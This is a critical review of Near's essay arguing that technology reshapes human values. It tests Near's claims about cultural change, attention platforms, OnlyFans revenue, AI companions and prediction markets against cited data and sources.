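Near thinks forecasters should ask what people will do with a new technology after everything that happens in the meantime has changed them, but that most ask what people today would do with it. When electricity was new, nobody forecast how much of it would go to mining bitcoin or choosing advertisements. Near often hears people say they can't wait for humanity to explore the stars, and replies that the people of 20 or 100 years from now, who will decide what to build, may have quite different goals.

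As a child, Near made the same kind of mistake about the internet. On first learning about it, Near imagined how well it would match people with friends, partners and employers. Near thinks it did that, but had not predicted that loneliness would rise among young people who spend a lot of time online.

Ribbonfarm's *Welcome to the Future Nauseous* (2012) has a different complaint about futurism, that forecasters miss how people fail to notice the future when it arrives. The two complaints fit together, because if wants change gradually and people adjust as they go, someone in 2045 may see nothing odd about living in a way that would horrify a reader today.

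Near's objection is sound but hard to act on. A forecaster would have to work out what will shape people's values, what those values will be, and what people will do with them, and an error at any stage would carry into the next. Near mostly avoids this difficulty by extending trends that had already begun. Near also concedes that many basic human values have stayed constant and that technology has mainly changed how people satisfy them. Ordinary forecasting is therefore still of some use. A forecaster can safely assume that people in 2045 will want company and status, even if it is hard to say where they will look for them.

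### Did technology cause the great cultural changes?

Near supports the first step partly by pointing to competition. Someone who refused to use the internet, phones or basic tools would struggle to hold a job, keep friends or even find food and shelter, so most people adopt what their neighbours adopt. This argument is persuasive, and it is enough to support the objection to other forecasts.

Near then goes much further, writing that technology "caused" all of the cultural changes that seem most important. Near's examples are city-states, the abolition of slavery, votes for women, universal education and mutually assured destruction. But for most of them Near makes only the far weaker claim that technology "influenced" the change.

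Near credits birth control and household machines, such as washing machines and refrigerators, for women getting the vote. But women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893, before electric washing machines were on sale. Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971, although their country was rich and full of household appliances. Labour-saving machines may have helped women to organise, but they can't explain the 78-year gap between the two countries. Law, religion and political campaigning must explain much of it.

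Near's account is that industry, transport and communication made the abolition of slavery possible. The historian Seymour Drescher made a serious case against this kind of explanation in *Econocide* (1977), where he argued that Britain's slave economy was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. On that view, a political and moral movement defeated an economic interest. Technology could also strengthen slavery. The cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibre from seeds, made slavery in the American South more profitable and helped it spread.

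Córdova and Schneier (2024), in *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt*, agree with Near that algorithms have split culture into niche groups, but they attribute the split to states and technology companies competing for influence over mass audiences. This matters for a forecast because the same algorithm could have different effects under a different owner or law. Near comes close to their view when blaming the market for the decline of OkCupid, a dating site that matched people well. Nothing replaced it in a decade, which Near also blames on the market, although engineers still knew how to build such a site.

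### Checking the hours and the money

Near supports the second step with figures about popular apps. Roblox, an online platform where children play games made by other users, had more monthly users than the United States has people, and they spent over 7 billion hours a month on it. Split among 340 million people, 7 billion hours is about 21 hours each, or around 40 minutes a day, and the average is lower if there were more users. For most of them that is an ordinary hobby, though some children play all evening. The total is less than 0.2% of humanity's waking hours.

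Near's claim that young Americans spend about seven hours a day on their phones is much better support, because that would be over 40% of their waking time. Near gives no source for the seven-hour figure, though, and phone time includes messaging friends and getting directions to their houses, so it isn't all time away from other people. Near also says that 3.29 billion people, about 60% of everyone with internet access, use Meta's apps every day, but those apps include WhatsApp, which many people use mainly to talk to their families.

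The OnlyFans figure is wrong. Near wrote that the site made $6.5 billion of profit in a year, more than double the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Near noted that the graph beside this claim showed revenue, but said that margins were high enough for the claim to stand. TechSpot reported these figures from the company's filing:

| OnlyFans in 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments by fans | $6.63 billion |
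| Payouts to creators | $5.32 billion |
| Company revenue | $1.31 billion |
| Profit before tax | $0.66 billion |

Near's number is therefore close to what fans spent, and about ten times the profit. *OnlyFans reveals record-breaking revenue, raking in $6.6 billion last year* (Berger, 2024) separates spending from revenue in the same way. The analysis Near used, *Breaking Down OnlyFans' Stunning Economics* by the investor Matthew Ball, also separates them. It puts operating profit at $649 million. Ball calls the fans' payments "gross revenues", which may have caused the confusion.

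The comparison with AI companies also fails if it is about OnlyFans' profit. OpenAI alone expected revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, according to CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, which is more than five times what OnlyFans had earned before tax. The comparison does hold for what fans spent on OnlyFans in 2023. Growth rates in You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) imply that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning less than $2.5 billion a year at the end of 2023.

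The gap has since reversed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for the two AI companies by July 2026. OnlyFans had revenue of $1.6 billion in the year to November 2025, according to Benzinga's *OnlyFans Owner Took More Than $700 Million in Dividends Before His Death* (2026). Annualised revenue projects a recent period over a full year, so for fast-growing companies it is higher than the past year's actual revenue, but adjusting for this could not close a sixtyfold gap.

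OnlyFans was still growing in 2024, when RTÉ reported that its fan accounts rose by 24% to 377.5 million. AI companies grew much faster, but a business that pays for an AI to write code isn't buying an escape from reality. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much of life people spend in virtual worlds.

### Does successful content lose touch with reality?

For the third step, Near describes how platforms changed as they competed for attention. Facebook began as a way to talk to friends, became a feed of nearby activity, and then filled with AI-generated images. YouTube moved from short funny clips to long videos whose thumbnails show things that don't exist. Near regularly opens social media apps without an account to see what they show a stranger. In one session on YouTube Shorts, more than half of the recommended videos showed young women in sexually suggestive ways, and most of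 the rest seemed to have nothing to do with reality.

This is a good way to find out what a platform shows new visitors, but it doesn't show what people choose once the app knows their tastes. Near also never says how to measure decoherence. Novels, myths and soap operas also depicted things that never happened, so invented content alone can't be enough to show decoherence. Near's more specific idea is that platforms now test huge numbers of videos and promote whatever holds attention, without rewarding truth or usefulness.

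The worry is older than these platforms. A critic at Techgnosis recalls predicting, when *Twin Peaks* was on television, that the spread of digital channels would "savage" the reality people shared. Near quotes the philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who wrote in 1981 about images that replace the things they once represented. The change may have been under way for decades, or it may be a kind of change that always seems new.

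OnlyFans is a better example here than it was for the second step. Ball says many fans pay for a fantasy of connection, and that a popular creator's staff often write the "personal" replies. Near considers only the possibility that artificial creators will replace real ones. Ball is unsure whether that will happen or whether people will instead pay more for a real person because imitations are everywhere.

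Music provides an early test of Near's predictions. Near named it as one of two popular kinds of short video that still had some connection to reality, because humans made most of it, but predicted that this would "not last long". The music streaming service Deezer has found that AI-generated tracks are a large and growing share of its uploads but only a small share of its streams.

Near correctly predicted how much AI music people would make, but people have so far heard less of it than Near expected. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which probably keeps the number of listeners down, though another company could decide differently. Background music in short videos may also change faster than the songs people choose for themselves.

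### Will children stop spending time with other people?

Near starts the fourth step from the saying that people become the average of the five people they spend the most time with. Near says that for a heavy user of these apps, the five may include streamers, chatbots and cartoon animals. The content works as personality capture, shaping viewers into people who want more of it. Because the best content differs from person to person, Near expects everyone to end up in a separate "walled garden", with fewer values in common.

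The saying about five people isn't a scientific finding, and Near left the section on neurology unfinished. People also leave their walled gardens, as Near did by meeting Twitter acquaintances in person.

Near makes the essay's boldest claim in an aside about Character AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters: if its growth continues for five to ten years, "most kids will end up not interacting with other humans much at all". In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22. A third had used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

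If only 7% lack a strong in-person friendship, at least 26% of the whole sample have both a strong in-person friendship and an AI companion. That is nearly four-fifths of those with an AI companion, so only a minority of them could have replaced all their close friends with a chatbot.

Near's deadline is roughly 2029 to 2035, so a survey from 2026 can't settle the question. The survey also didn't cover younger children, and people can have a strong friendship with someone they see once a month, so hours spent with other people would be a better measure. Still, for the claim to come true, human contact would have to collapse within a few years, and there was little sign of that by late 2026.

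A milder version has more support. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed young people in 11 countries. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of them found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives, as Crossmap News reported in *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). In the Gallup survey, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Chatbots may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to chatbots because they already were. Either way, AI is taking over some conversations that people used to have with each other.

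### Predictions with and without a test

Near ends the argument with a list of predictions. Several are close to something that statisticians or pollsters already measure:

| Prediction | Possible measure | What Near leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility keeps falling | Births per woman | Which countries, and until when |
| Fewer Americans think democracy works | A poll question repeated each year | Which question |
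| Wealth becomes more concentrated in free-market countries | Share owned by the richest 1% | A date |
| Men's and women's preferences diverge | The gap between them in repeated surveys | Which preferences |
| More people identify as LGBTQ, and the share who are transgender women doubles at least twice | Repeated surveys of identity | A starting figure and a date |

The last prediction is the most exact, since two doublings make a fourfold rise. But it has no date, so it can't be proven wrong, because the second doubling could always come later. A rise in any of these figures would also be weak evidence for Near's theory. More people may describe themselves as LGBTQ because it has become safer to tell a pollster, and fertility was falling in many countries long before smartphones.

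The fertility prediction also shows why the missing details matter. South Korea, which has one of the lowest rates in the world, went from 0.72 births per woman in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024, its first rise in nine years. The increase refutes the prediction if Near meant every country in every year, but it hardly matters if Near meant the world average over several decades.

OnlyFans is an extreme case of the wealth inequality Near has in mind. Ball cites an estimate that the top 10% of accounts collected 73% of the money, and the owner received $472 million in dividends for 2023. But inequality on one site in one year doesn't show that a whole country is becoming less equal.

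Near's predictions about finance have held up best so far. Near predicted that people would turn many more things into tradable assets, and that regulators would increasingly fail to stop them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes 2026 as the year prediction markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry, and from "semi-illegal" to having the US president's son as an adviser. Next Event Horizon's *Would The CFTC Actually Limit Or Ban Prop Bets And Parlays?* says Selig, who heads the federal regulator, is on the industry's side. It adds that parlays, which combine several bets into one, make up about a quarter of recent volume on Kalshi.

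*CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning that the CFTC issued after two disciplinary cases at Kalshi involving fraud and the misuse of private information. The regulator is still policing cheating in a market it has allowed to grow, which is roughly what Near expected. Near was a leading Kalshi user, and in *Kalshi CFTC Market Limits* had hoped for higher betting limits.

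Other predictions are too vague to score. One is about "strange subcultures", which nobody counts. Near says a few small groups will decide humanity's direction and claims to know who some of them will be, but doesn't name them. Near also says nothing will ever unify culture again, except possibly war, threats of extinction or wireheading (directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres). Those exceptions cover most of the events that might prove Near wrong. The prediction that "many countries collapse" has a deadline of a decade or two, but Near doesn't say how many countries or define collapse, and admits to having no specifics.

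### Near's advice

Near's most direct advice is to practise "memetic immunity", the ability to resist content designed to hold attention. Near says that anyone who can't stay off Twitter or TikTok for more than an hour should learn to. The advice follows from the third and fourth steps, but it is easy enough to be worth trying even for someone who doubts both.

Near also recommends that people with this immunity adopt new technology early, arguing that competition punishes those who refuse new tools. People without it are in danger of personality capture, and Near says they should find "a log cabin in the middle of nowhere". That is probably a joke, since Near has just argued that people who give up technology struggle to find work and friends.

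Near wants readers to be ready for a crisis and to have allies they can trust in one. This advice depends mainly on the prediction that countries will collapse, which doesn't follow from any of the four steps. Near is "really uncertain" about building up capital, but thinks money will give its owners more and more leverage, which depends on the prediction about wealth. Near is much surer about integrity, and says being trusted matters far more than making a quick profit, "perhaps infinitely so". Near gives no argument for this, though the third step suggests one. If most of what people see online is fake, a person whose word is reliable becomes more valuable.

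The first step of Near's argument gives a better reason to build up allies, capital and a good reputation. If technology is going to change what people want, nobody can plan in detail for their own future wants, so it makes sense to collect things that are useful for almost any goal.
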